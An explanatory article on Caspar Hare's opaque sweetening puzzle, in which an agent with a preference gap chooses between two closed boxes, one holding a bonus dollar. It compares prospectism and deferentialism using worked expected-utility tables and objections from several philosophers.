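# Opaque sweetening: choosing between gambles when preferences have gaps

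## What is the puzzle of the two opaque boxes?

Opaque sweetening is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring. The puzzle arises for agents whose preferences have gaps. Such an agent might prefer neither of two careers to the other, yet not find them equally good, so that a small bonus added to one does not settle the choice. In *Take the sugar*, Caspar Hare (2010) imagines two things of this kind hidden in closed boxes, with a dollar added to one box, and asks whether the agent must take the box with the dollar. Philosophers still disagree. Hare worked out one rule that requires the agent to take it and another that allows the agent to leave it, and he leaned towards the first.

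In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield reproduce his description of the game. You have a preference gap between two items, A and B. Your host shows you both items, a dollar, a coin and two opaque boxes. She tosses the coin to decide which item goes in which box, without letting you see the result. She tosses it again to decide which box gets the dollar, and you see her put it in the right-hand box. You now think it equally likely that the right-hand box holds A and the dollar while the left holds B, and that the right-hand box holds B and the dollar while the left holds A. You may take one box. You are clearly permitted to take the right-hand one, and the puzzle is whether you are required to.

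The puzzle depends on both the gap in your preferences and the closed lids. If you liked A and B equally, or liked one of them more, the extra dollar would make the right box the better choice, because you have no idea which item is in which box. If the boxes were open, you would see A and a dollar in one and B in the other (or the reverse), and you could take either, because an extra dollar does not make you prefer one item to the other.

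### Why a gap is not a tie

Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses the example of choosing between law school and a doctorate in philosophy. A successful lawyer has financial security, holidays in Majorca and social standing, while a philosophy professor has intellectual satisfaction, lazy mornings and a good deal of freedom at work. You might weigh these up and prefer neither life. In decision theory, that alone does not make you indifferent, because indifference means holding the two exactly equal.

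The small-improvement test tells the two attitudes apart. Suppose the law firm raises its offer by one dollar a year, and consider this argument:

1. By your lights, being a lawyer and being a philosopher are equally good.
2. Being a lawyer with the extra dollar is better than being a lawyer without it.
3. So being a lawyer with the extra dollar is better than being a philosopher.

The conclusion follows from the meaning of "equally good". On the definition that Bales and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Broome, two things are equal in value when neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. Being a lawyer with an extra dollar is better than being a lawyer, so if the two careers were equal, it would also be better than being a philosopher. The same would be true of any bonus, however small.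 Many people who are torn between two careers would find it absurd that a dollar a year should decide the matter. They can hardly deny that the extra dollar is an improvement, so they have to give up the claim that the careers are equally good. The test relies on people's judgments about their own preferences, and someone who sincerely reports that the dollar does decide the matter was indifferent all along.

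Bales and colleagues apply the test to a much graver choice. A flood threatens your mother and an avalanche threatens your father, and you can reach only one of them in time. You love both and have no preference about whom to save. Then you remember that the government pays for grief counselling for relatives of flood victims but not for relatives of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, so saving your father is now slightly better than before, but this still doesn't persuade you to save him rather than your mother. Preference gaps can also arise in less painful choices, such as one between bowling and a picnic. If the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents, the picnic is slightly worse than before, but you need not then prefer bowling.

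In Hare's definition, A+ is A with a bonus and B+ is B with a bonus. You prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but you have no preference between A and B, between A+ and B, or between A and B+. Hare calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". According to Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz treated the same insensitivity as the mark of incommensurability. The sweetening has to be mild because, as Doody points out, if you prefer A+ to A strongly enough, you may also prefer A+ to B. For example, a raise of a million dollars might well send you to law school.

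You cannot reliably spot a gap by watching someone choose once, since a person with a gap and a person with a tie may both pick either option. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, discussed the difficulty of telling indifference from incompleteness in 1954 and chose to build on the relation "is not preferred to". With that relation alone, a gap and a tie between A and B look alike, because in both cases you prefer neither. You can tell them apart by adding a third item, A+. You prefer A+ to A, but you do not prefer A+ to B or B to A, which would be impossible if A and B were tied.

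Economists call the phenomenon incomplete preferences, Doody calls it ambivalence, and Bales and colleagues describe agents who hold two goods to be incommensurate in value. Writers also disagree about what explains it. Some philosophers think that two careers can be incomparable, meaning that no comparison holds between them. Ruth Chang argues for a further relation, parity, between things that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Others think that it is vague which career is better. Bales and colleagues set aside the difference between parity and incomparability, and Doody treats ambivalence as a psychological state of the chooser, which may or may not match the real value of the options. The puzzle depends only on the pattern of preferences over A, A+, B and B+, so it arises on any account that allows an agent to have that pattern.

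### States, gambles and prospects

Choosing a closed box is a choice under uncertainty, which decision theorists describe in terms of states and gambles. A state is one way the world might be, specified in enough detail to settle what each option would give you. Hare's game has two relevant states, A in the right box and B in the right box. A gamble is an option that yields a definite outcome in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelet. Cracking it gives a large omelet if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten, while leaving it out gives a small omelet either way. Taking the right box is also a gamble, with A+ as its outcome in one state and B+ in the other.

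A gamble's prospect is its possible outcomes and their probabilities, without the information about which state yields which outcome. The prospect of taking the right box is an even chance of A+ or B+. Two different gambles can have the same prospect. For example, a bet that pays ten dollars if a fair coin lands heads has the same prospect as one that pays ten dollars if it lands tails, although the two never pay out together.

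The distinction goes back to two ways of building the theory. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated the objects of choice as lotteries, which are prospects as the term is used here. Savage treated them as acts that assign a consequence to each state. Hare's options are functions from states to prizes, so his framework resembles Savage's in this respect, according to *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024). Had he started from lotteries, his framework would have lacked the information about states that the puzzle depends on.

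Comparing options state by state makes sense only if your choice has no bearing on which state is actual. Bales and colleagues give the example of someone who hears an air-raid siren and reasons that he will either die in the raid or not, and that in either case he would rather not be in an uncomfortable shelter. This ignores the fact that sheltering makes him less likely to die. Hare's puzzle avoids this problem because the coin has already landed when you choose, and your choice neither affects how it fell nor gives you any evidence about it.

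In a prospect, the outcome labelled A has to include everything you care about, so that getting A after heads is worth the same to you as getting A after tails. Someone who especially enjoyed winning on heads would face different outcomes in the two states, and Doody notes that it would be a mistake to label both with the same letter.

### Why expected utility gives no answer

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty tells an agent to maximize expected utility. A utility function *u* assigns each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers and equal numbers for outcomes between which it is indifferent. To evaluate a gamble, you multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results. For the right and left boxes this gives

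EU(right) = 0.5 × *u*(A+) + 0.5 × *u*(B+)

EU(left) = 0.5 × *u*(B) + 0.5 × *u*(A)

An agent without preference gaps can compare the boxes by their expected values. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 6, and the dollar adds 0.1 to whichever item it accompanies. Then the right box has an expected value of 8.1 and the left box 8, so the agent should take the right box.

A utility function ranks every option against every other, so no single one can represent your preferences in Hare's puzzle. You don't prefer A to B, so *u*(A) can't be larger than *u*(B), and you don't prefer B to A, so *u*(B) can't be larger than *u*(A). The two must therefore be equal. But you prefer A+ to A, so *u*(A+) must be larger than *u*(A), and hence larger than *u*(B). The function would then represent you as preferring A+ to B, a preference you don't have. Without a utility function, there is no expected utility to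 maximize.

The theory excludes such agents by assuming completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second or the second at least as good as the first. A preference gap, as Francis and Gustafsson define it, occurs when neither holds. Doody observes that theorists have often assumed completeness for mathematical convenience, without defending it as a requirement of rationality, and *Constructive Decision Theory* lists Savage among those who argued that rationality does not require it.

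Bales and colleagues also argue that our limited minds may exempt us from completeness. An agent's actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, and ranking them all coherently would take enormous, perhaps infinite, computing power. If a rule can bind only those able to follow it, completeness cannot bind humans. Bales and colleagues do not expect this to persuade defenders of the standard theory, who could reply that completeness is an ideal that real agents only approach. Francis and Gustafsson, by contrast, think it far from clear that incomplete preferences are rational at all. If such preferences are irrational, Hare's question does not arise for rational agents. If they are rational, the standard theory needs an addition, because it gives no guidance on choosing between the two boxes.

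### The same prospects, compared differently

Much of the difficulty comes from comparing Hare's game with a simpler one. Bales and colleagues simplified it from one of Hare's cases and call it One Opaque Box. A coin toss determines whether your host puts A or B into a single closed box, and you do not see which. She then offers you the box with or without a dollar on top. Everyone in the debate agrees that you should take the dollar. The table shows what each option yields in each state of the two games.

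| | Two boxes: take right | Two boxes: take left | One box: take box and dollar | One box: take box alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is in the right box, or in the only box | A+ | B | A+ | A |
| B is in the right box, or in the only box | B+ | A | B+ | B |
| Prospect | even chance of A+ and B+ | even chance of A and B | even chance of A+ and B+ | even chance of A and B |

The bottom row is the same for both games. Taking the right box has the prospect of taking the box and the dollar, and taking the left box has the prospect of taking the box alone. (This depends on the coin being fair. If A were more likely than B to end up in the right box, it would be less likely to end up in the left one, and the left box would no longer match the plain box.)

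The upper rows differ. In the one-box game, both options involve the same item in each state, so you compare A+ with A or B+ with B, and you prefer the version with the dollar. In the two-box game, you compare A+ with B or B+ with A, and you have no preference in either state. Doody's version uses a voucher for an Alpine ski trip, a voucher for a beach vacation and a twenty-dollar bonus. If the coin landed heads, you are in fact choosing between skiing with twenty dollars and the beach without it. If it landed tails, you are choosing between the beach with twenty dollars and skiing without it. You would have no preference in either case if you could see what each option contained.

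If all that matters about an option is its possible outcomes and how likely each one is, then you must take the right box, just as you must take the dollar in the one-box game. But you know, before the boxes are opened, that you do not prefer what is in the right box to what is in the left, so it is hard to see why you must take it.

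## What does a rule that looks only at outcomes and their probabilities recommend?

Prospectism, the rule Hare leaned towards, requires you to take the right-hand box. It evaluates an option by its prospect alone, and it deals with your missing preferences by considering every coherent way you could fill them in.

### Filling in the gaps

A completion of an agent's preferences is a gapless set of preferences that keeps every preference the agent already has. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and has a preference gap between B and each of them. A completion can place B in any of five positions: above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A. Every completion ranks A+ above A, because the agent already has that preference.

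A ranking of three items does not settle choices between gambles, because it leaves out how much better one item is than another. A completion therefore has to rank gambles, not only sure things. If it also satisfies the remaining axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, there is a utility function whose expected values put the gambles in the same order. This function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. An agent whose preferences have gaps therefore has a set of utility functions, one for each completion.

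Prospectism applies the standard theory to every completion in the set. You may choose an option if and only if, on at least one completion, no other option has a higher expected utility. Bales and colleagues illustrate the rule with an open choice among A+, A and B. You may take A+ or B, because each is best on some completions, but you may not take A, because A+ is better than A on all of them.

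### The two boxes on two utility functions

We can apply the rule to the closed boxes using two utility functions from opposite ends of the set. The first, *u1*, assigns 10 to A and 0 to B, while the second, *u2*, assigns 0 to A and 10 to B. On both functions, the dollar adds 1 to either item.

| | A | A+ | B | B+ | Right box | Left box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u1* | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
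| *u2* | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and B+ above B. They rank A and B in opposite orders, even when a dollar is added to one of them, and this is how a set of functions represents a preference gap. Yet both functions rank the right box higher, 6 to 5.

The result does not depend on these numbers. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) includes a short proof that the right box wins on every completion. Subtract the expected utility of the left box from that of the right, and the terms can be grouped like this:

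EU(right) − EU(left) = 0.5 × [*u*(A+) − *u*(A)] + 0.5 × [*u*(B+) − *u*(B)]

You prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, so both brackets are positive on any completion. The comparison between A and B drops out because each box is equally likely to hold either item.

Prospectism never adds one function's numbers to another's, so multiplying every number on *u2* by a hundred would not change its verdict. It therefore avoids the hard question of how strongly one side of you favours A compared with how strongly the other side favours B.

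Others used sets of utility functions this way before Hare. Bales and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Paul Weirich and, before him, to the statistician I. J. Good. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* dates Good's version to 1952 and adds two more, Isaac Levi's V-admissibility and Amartya Sen's intersection maximization. Economists who study incomplete preferences mostly work with such sets too. In Doody's summary, you prefer X to Y if every function in your set ranks X above Y, are indifferent if every function ranks them equally, and have a gap if the functions disagree. These theories differ in detail, but they all recommend the box with the bonus.

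### A third option that is nobody's favourite

One of the differences in detail matters when there are more than two options. Hare's rule permits any option that is best on some completion. The economists' definition of preference naturally suggests permitting any option that no single rival beats on every completion. With two options the tests agree, because one option is best on no completion exactly when the other beats it on all of them, but with three options they can disagree.

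Suppose you can have A, B or a compromise, C, that is worth 4 on both *u1* and *u2*. C ranks second on each function. Any weighted average of *u1* and *u2* is also a completion, because it keeps the preferences on which the two agree. On any such average, C is still worth 4, while either A or B is worth at least 5. Hare's rule therefore forbids C. The second test permits C, because A does not beat it on *u2* and B does not beat it on *u1*.

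Hare's rule seems to give the better answer here. You could always toss a coin of your own, taking A on heads and B on tails. That plan is worth 5 on both functions and on every average of them, so it beats C everywhere, and once you count it among your options the second test forbids C as well. If C were worth 6, it would be better than tossing the coin. It would also be best on the even average of *u1* and *u2*, where A and B are worth 5 each, and Hare's rule would permit it. (This depends on counting the averages as completions. On *u1* and *u2* alone, C would still come second.)

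*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* gives a more everyday case of the same kind, drawn from Levi's work. You are choosing a dessert and care only about health and taste. Apple pie is the tastiest and least healthy, a bowl of blueberries is the healthiest and least tasty, and a cantaloupe cake is slightly tastier than the blueberries and slightly healthier than the pie. You have no preference between any two of them. Your preferences among the three desserts alone allow a completion that puts the cake first. But you may feel that no way of weighing health against taste would make the cake your favourite. A set of utility functions can represent this, unlike a list of your preferences between pairs of desserts. Your preferences between gambles provide the missing information. If you would rather toss a coin between pie and blueberries than have the cake, no completion can put the cake above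 both.

Hare's rule also ignores how many completions favour an option, since one is enough to permit it. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes refining the rule by using the rankings from all the completions. None of this affects the choice between the two closed boxes, because there are only two options and every completion favours the right-hand box.

### The argument from the one-box game

Hare gave two arguments for taking the bonus. One starts from the one-box game, where everyone agrees that you must take the dollar. It relies on what he called Prospects Determine Permissibility, the principle that what you may rationally do depends only on the prospects of your options. Since the two games offer the same prospects, the principle requires you to take the right-hand box as well.

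The dispute is about the principle itself. One argument for it is that the standard theory already obeys it for agents without gaps, because an option's expected utility depends only on the utilities and probabilities of its outcomes. Someone who rejects the principle has to explain why gaps should make it matter which state yields which outcome.

Bales and colleagues think that you must take the dollar in the one-box game because in every state you prefer the outcome with the dollar, which is not so in the two-box game. This explains the one-box verdict as well as Hare's principle does, so the verdict is not evidence for one over the other. Prospectism implies that an agent who treats the two games differently must be irrational. Bales and colleagues also find this implausible, but a prospectist would accept it.

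Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism's advice depends on the odds. Suppose your host rolls a die instead of tossing a coin. In the one-box game, she puts A in the box on a six and B otherwise, and you should obviously still take the dollar. In the two-box game, she puts A in the right box on a six and B there otherwise, and the other item goes in the left box. The prospects of the two games no longer match, because the plain right box gives you a one-in-six chance of A, while the left box, which comes with the dollar, gives you a five-in-six chance. According to Bales and colleagues, prospectism now permits you to take either box, and it requires you to take the dollar only when the odds are exactly even.

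We can check this with *u1* and *u2*. Let *p* be the probability that the right box holds A.

On *u1*: EU(right) = 11*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 10*p*, and EU(left) = 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 10*p*

On *u2*: EU(right) = 1*p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 − 10*p*, and EU(left) = 10*p*

The right box is better on *u1* when *p* is above 0.45 and on *u2* when *p* is below 0.55. Between those values it is better on both, and you must take it. When *p* is 0.45 or less, or 0.55 or more, the left box is at least as good on one of the functions, and you may take either. So you can be required to take the right box even when the odds are not exactly even, but with these numbers they have to be close.

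How close *p* must be to 0.5 depends on the width of the set of completions. Suppose that A is worth up to *W* more than B on some completions and up to *W* less on others, and that the dollar always adds 1. The rule then requires you to take the bonus when *p* lies between 0.5 − 1/(2*W*) and 0.5 + 1/(2*W*).

| Largest difference between A and B on any completion (*W*) | Probabilities at which you must take the bonus |
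|---|---|
| 1.5 | between 0.17 and 0.83 |
| 2 | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 10 | between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| 100 | between 0.495 and 0.505 |
| no limit | 0.5 only |

If every further dollar also adds 1, then *W* is the number of dollars a bonus would have to exceed to settle the choice with the lids open. Someone who would choose either of A and B over the other if it came with more than two extra dollars has a narrow gap, and must take the closed box with the dollar over a wide range of odds. The complaint is literally true only of someone whom no sum would move. That may well be the position of someone choosing between saving their mother and saving their father, so the complaint applies most fully to the gravest choices.

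With the die, *p* is one in six, and prospectism requires you to take the right box only if *W* is below 1.5. So for nearly everyone with a substantial gap, Bales and colleagues are right that the rule allows either box. They think this shows a mismatch between the rule and the intuition behind it, because in the one-box game you should take the dollar whatever the odds.

A prospectist can reply that the die, unlike the coin, gives you a reason to take the left box. That box is now far more likely to hold A, and if you are drawn to A, this can outweigh a dollar. In the one-box game, the plain box never has such an advantage, because both options give you the same item. The requirement to take the bonus should lapse once the odds are uneven enough, and sooner if the difference between A and B might matter a great deal to you.

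Bales and colleagues also consider a rule that would require the bonus at any odds. It forbids an option if one of its possible outcomes is worse than some possible outcome of a rival and none of its outcomes is better than any of the rival's. This rules out the left box whether your host uses a coin or a die. But they point out that the rule sometimes forbids every option. Suppose you have gaps between A, B and C that remain when small bonuses are added, and you must choose one of three gambles. The first yields A or C+, the second A+ or B, and the third B+ or C. The rule forbids the first because A is worse than A+, the second because B is worse than B+, and the third because C is worse than C+.

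### The argument from considerations

Hare also argues from reasons, without mentioning prospects. You know that taking the right box will get you a dollar that taking the left won't, which counts in its favour, and you know of nothing that counts in favour of the left box over the right. It is irrational to do something you have no reason to do when you have a reason to do something else, so you must take the right box.

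*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* defends this argument by imagining that someone later asks you to explain your choice. If you took the box with the bonus, you can mention the bonus, but if you took the other box, you have nothing useful to say. You can't say that it might have contained A, because the first box might have contained A too, and the same goes for B. You might point out that the boxes differ in size, but you don't care about size. If B is in the plain box, B's attractions are a reason to take that box, but you don't have that reason because you don't know that B is inside.

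Bales and colleagues accept that you should do what you have a reason to do if you have no reason to do anything else, but they deny that the dollar is the right kind of reason. They offer two readings of the claim that it is. On the first, you prefer any outcome with the dollar to any outcome without it, which is false because you don't prefer A+ to B. On the second, you prefer having the dollar if other things are equal. That is true, but you know that other things are not equal, because taking the right box also means giving up whichever item is in the left one.

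The first reading is too strict. Even in the one-box game, you don't prefer every outcome with the dollar to every outcome without it, since A+ and B are both possible and you don't prefer A+ to B. On this reading, the dollar would give you no reason to take it even in that game, where everyone agrees that you must. We could ask instead whether you prefer the outcome with the dollar in each state. You do in the one-box game but not in the two-box game. But Hare and his critics disagree about whether to compare options state by state, so a critic cannot assume this second reading without begging the question.

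### Two Charitable Boxes

Bales and colleagues raise a stronger objection with a case where Hare's reasoning seems to go wrong. Your house has burnt down with everything in it, and a charity offers you a voucher for one of two clothes shops. Shop A sells suits, which might help you get a promotion if you wore one to the monthly management meeting. Shop B sells casual clothes, which would be comfortable at home and on the beach. You have a preference gap between the vouchers. The charity tossed a coin to decide which voucher to put in which of two closed boxes, and added a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin landed heads, the charity also put a suit in each box.

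| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | voucher A, a suit and a dollar | voucher B and a dollar |
| Left box | voucher B and a suit | voucher A |

You very strongly prefer voucher B with a suit to anything that includes voucher A, because you would be comfortable most of the time and still impress your bosses. The left box gives you an even chance of this, so it seems clear that you should take it. But when the reasons are listed separately, each box gives you an even chance of voucher A, of voucher B and of a suit, and only the right box gives you a dollar. Hare's reasoning therefore implies, absurdly, that you must take the right box.

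Bales and colleagues conclude that you can't break your reasons down into reasons about the separate parts of an outcome. In the original game, your reasons must be about the four whole outcomes, A, A+, B and B+.

The case is an objection to a way of counting reasons, but not to prospectism. Suppose on one completion the outcomes with voucher A are worth between 10 and 13, voucher B is worth 0, or 1 with the dollar, and voucher B with a suit is worth 60. The left box then has an expected utility of 35 and the right box 7. On another completion, which favours voucher B, the outcomes with voucher A are worth between 0 and 3, voucher B is worth 10, or 11 with the dollar, and voucher B with a suit is still worth 60. The left box then has an expected utility of 30 and the right box 7. As long as your preference for voucher B with a suit is strong enough on every completion, prospectism requires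 you to take the left box.

We can restate the considerations argument in terms of whole outcomes. In Hare's game, the left box gives you an even chance of A or B, and the right box gives you an even chance of something you prefer to A or something you prefer to B. Each outcome of the left box can therefore be matched with an equally likely outcome of the right box that you prefer to it, an idea closely related to stochastic dominance. In the charity's game, the left box's chance of voucher B with a suit has no such match, so the restated argument does not imply that you should take the right box. But the restated argument compares outcomes across different states, just as Prospects Determine Permissibility does, so it gives less independent support to Hare's conclusion.

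### The lawyer and the poet

Francis and Gustafsson restate the considerations argument, starting from the respects in which you care about an outcome. Suppose you could become a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling, and you have a preference gap between the two. One gamble makes you a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The other makes you a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, and adds a dollar to your salary either way.

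The second gamble is ahead on fulfilment if the coin lands heads, when it makes you a poet, and the first is ahead by the same amount on tails, so the two are equally good overall in this respect. To compare them on money, suppose a lawyer earns 150,000 dollars and a poet 30,000. On heads, the first gamble pays 119,999 dollars more than the second. On tails, the second pays 120,001 dollars more than the first. Since the coin is fair, the second gamble pays a dollar more on average. You care only about money and fulfilment, so you should prefer the second gamble.

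Two Charitable Boxes does not undermine this version. In the charity's game you care about having comfortable clothes, a suit for the meeting, and money. Each box gives you an even chance of comfortable clothes. The left box guarantees you a suit for the meeting, because it contains a suit on heads and a voucher to buy one on tails. The right box gives you a suit only on heads, since on tails you get just the casual voucher and a dollar. So you have a reason to take the left box. The earlier list left out this reason because it counted the suit and the suit voucher as separate attractions, as if a second suit were worth as much to you as the first.

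The restatement still depends on choosing the right respects. Suppose one box contains a dollar and either a left glove on heads or a right glove on tails, while another contains both gloves on heads and nothing on tails. If you count the left glove and the right glove as separate attractions, the boxes differ only by the dollar. But you want a pair, which only the second box can give you. Francis and Gustafsson define a consideration as any respect in which you prefer an outcome or a gamble, which is broad enough to include having a pair. In the career case no such combination can cause trouble, because both gambles give you an even chance of each whole career, so any mixture of pay and fulfilment you might care about is equally likely on either gamble, apart from the dollar.

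But the restatement does assume that an advantage in one state can cancel an advantage in another. A critic can object that the coin has landed only one way, and that whichever way it landed, you don't prefer what the second gamble gives you to what the first would have given you. The never-worse principle is based on this idea.

Francis and Gustafsson give an example in which such cancelling looks reasonable. An employer offers you a choice between a salary of 160,000 dollars with 35 days of holiday and a mystery package, which is equally likely to be 100,000 dollars with 55 days or 200,000 dollars with 5 days. You might have no preference between the plain offer and either possible package. But the mystery package averages 150,000 dollars and 30 days, so the plain offer is better on average in both money and holidays. If you value both linearly, so that each extra dollar or day is worth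 as much to you as the last, Francis and Gustafsson expect you to prefer the plain offer to the mystery package, even though you don't prefer it to either possible package. Prospectism also recommends the plain offer, provided that every completion values money and holidays in the same linear way. Someone who insists on comparing options state by state has to say that you could reasonably take the mystery package. That view is possible, but it is harder to accept here than in Hare's game, where refusing the bonus costs only a dollar.

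## Why might it be permissible to refuse the bonus?

You can also compare the two boxes one state at a time. However the coin landed, you do not prefer what is in the right-hand box to what is in the left-hand one, so you cannot miss out on anything you would have preferred by taking the left box. Under the never-worse principle, you are not required to prefer or choose an option if there is no state in which you prefer its outcome to the other option's. This permits you to leave the dollar in the two-box game but not in the one-box game, where you prefer the version with the dollar however the coin landed.

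The principle is trivial for agents without preference gaps. If they don't prefer the other outcome, they find their own at least as good, and nobody thinks they must give up an option that is at least as good in every state. The dispute is about whether the principle also holds for agents with gaps, who can lack a preference for the other outcome without finding their own at least as good.

### Four versions of the principle

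Philosophers have stated the idea in several ways. Hare called his version Recognition, and Bales and colleagues call theirs Competitiveness. Schoenfield (2014) defends a principle she calls LINK in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*. Francis and Gustafsson think the idea is mistaken and argue against a version they call Statewise Maximality.

| Version | When it applies | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
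| Recognition (Hare) | You know that you have no preference between the outcomes of two options | You may choose either |
| Competitiveness (Bales and colleagues) | In every state, an option's outcome is no worse than that of any alternative on offer | You may choose that option |
| LINK, second half (Schoenfield) | You are rationally certain that neither of two options will bring about more value than the other | You need not choose the one, and you need not choose the other |
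| Statewise Maximality (Francis and Gustafsson) | You may rationally have preferences on which, in no state, you prefer the other gamble's outcome | You need not prefer the other gamble |

All four allow you to refuse the bonus in Hare's game, but they differ elsewhere. Recognition and LINK apply only if neither option's outcome is better in any state. Competitiveness and Statewise Maximality also cover an option that is sometimes better and never worse. (LINK has a first half too, which requires you to choose an option if you are certain that it will bring about more value.)

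Competitiveness applies to choices from all the available options, while Statewise Maximality applies to preferences between two gambles. Suppose your host adds a third box, which always holds the same item as the left box plus a dollar. The left box is worse than the third box in every state, so Competitiveness no longer permits you to take it. But you do not prefer the right box's contents to the left's in any state, so Statewise Maximality still allows you not to prefer the right box to the left.

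Schoenfield's principle is about value, which she takes to be independent of anyone's attitudes, though she notes that you can restate it in terms of preferences. She also draws from it a constraint on expected value. Let V(X) be the value of the outcome that option X would in fact bring about, and let *p* be your rational probabilities. Then:

1. If *p*(V(X) > V(Y)) = 1, then EV(X) > EV(Y).
2. If *p*(V(X) > V(Y)) = 0 and *p*(V(Y) > V(X)) = 0, then neither EV(X) > EV(Y) nor EV(Y) > EV(X).

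Statewise Maximality leaves you free to prefer the right box. The constraint on expected value goes further and implies that the right box does not have the higher expected value, so anyone who ranks it higher on that ground is mistaken.

### Deferentialism

Hare also worked out a complete rule for choosing that permits refusal, and called it deferentialism. Like prospectism, it starts from the set of completions of your preferences, but it lets you use a different completion in each state, whereas prospectism uses a single completion for all of them. You may choose an option if and only if there is some way of assigning completions to states on which no alternative has a higher expected utility.

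We can try this with the functions *u1* and *u2* from the last section. On *u1*, A is worth 10 and B is worth 0. On *u2*, these values are reversed, and on both functions the dollar adds 1. Suppose heads put B in the right box and tails put A there. We can assign the two functions to the two states in four ways.

| Function for heads | Function for tails | Right box | Left box |
|---|---|---|---|
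| *u1* | *u1* | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| *u2* | *u2* | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| *u1* | *u2* | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 |
| *u2* | *u1* | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 11 = 11 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 |

Prospectism uses only the assignments with the same utility function for heads and tails, and the right box does better on both. Deferentialism also allows *u1* for heads and *u2* for tails. The left box does much better on that assignment, so deferentialism permits taking the left box as well as the right.

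The rule is based on the thought that you could settle your gap between A and B+ either way if you saw the boxes open, and that nothing obliges you to settle it the same way after heads as after tails. This freedom makes no difference in the one-box game. Both options contain the same item in each state, so the dollar adds 1 whichever function you use, and you must take it. It also doesn't matter whether the coin is fair. When you use *u1* for heads and *u2* for tails, the left box is ahead in both states, so it has the higher expected utility at any odds. Deferentialism therefore gives the same answers when your host rolls a die, as Bales and colleagues wanted, whereas prospectism does not.

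Mixing functions creates a problem because it means adding numbers from different utility functions, each with an arbitrary unit. Imagine an agent with no gaps who values money linearly and is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins two dollars on heads and loses ten on tails. The bet is plainly bad, but if the agent could measure utility in units a hundred times smaller on heads, winning would count for 200 and losing for 10, and the rule would permit it. Deferentialism therefore needs a common unit for all the functions before it gives sensible advice. The table uses the dollar, which adds 1 on both functions. The right unit is less obvious when completions disagree about how much money matters. Schoenfield notes that the rule involves additional machinery and leaves its merits for others to assess, but she thinks it is a good place to start because she knows of no other worked-out rule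 that is consistent with LINK.

### The argument from full information

If you could see inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them and would think it fine to take the one without the dollar. You know this even with the boxes closed. Hare thought it at least permissible to defer to a version of yourself who is rational, shares your tastes and knows more than you do. Deferentialism gets its name from this argument.

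Francis and Gustafsson set out the reasoning as an argument for Statewise Maximality. Applied to Hare's game, it runs:

1. In no state do you prefer the contents of the right box, so you may be certain that, with full information, you would not prefer the right box.
2. If you may be certain that you would not prefer the right box with full information, you may lack that preference now.
3. So you may lack a preference for the right box now.

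They accept the first premise, provided that learning where the items are need not change how you feel about them. The dispute is over the second premise.

The principle of deferring to your future preferences resembles a principle about belief called Reflection, according to which your present opinions should match those you expect to hold later. Reflection has well-known exceptions. You shouldn't adopt the confidence in your driving that you expect to have after several drinks, and some puzzles involve later selves with unusual information that others can't share. Bales and colleagues point out that neither problem arises here, because the self who has looked into the boxes is rational and has only learned where two items are. They also note that Krister Bykvist relies on deference to one's future preferences in his account of how to choose when the choice will change what one wants.

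But a rational, well-informed self can be the wrong one to copy. Francis and Gustafsson show this with a case they call Chancy Sugar, which involves no preference gaps. You prefer A+ to A, and a fair coin decides which you get.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar on heads | A+ | A |
| Sugar on tails | A | A+ |

You can be certain now that you will not be indifferent between these gambles once you know how the coin landed, since one will have given you A+ and the other A. Yet you should be indifferent now, because each gamble gives you an even chance of the bonus. So you should not always adopt an attitude that you are certain to have once you are informed.

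A defender of the second premise has to say which attitudes you may copy. One proposal is to copy only positive attitudes, which describe how two things are related, and not negative ones like "not indifferent", which describe how they are not. Francis and Gustafsson doubt that the distinction can be made precise, and they think that it would not help anyway. Your informed self will also be in the state of either preferring or dispreferring sugar on heads, which sounds positive, and you should not copy that either. (The proposal is an odd one for a defender in any case, since "does not prefer" looks negative.)

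Another proposal is to copy only those of your informed self's attitudes that settle what you may choose. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Your informed self will regard not betting as worse than one of the bets, but that alone doesn't make it permissible to bet. If each bet costs ten dollars and returns twelve when you are right, you gain two dollars half the time and lose ten the other half, an average loss of four dollars. You should therefore keep your money, even though you know that one of the bets would have turned out better.

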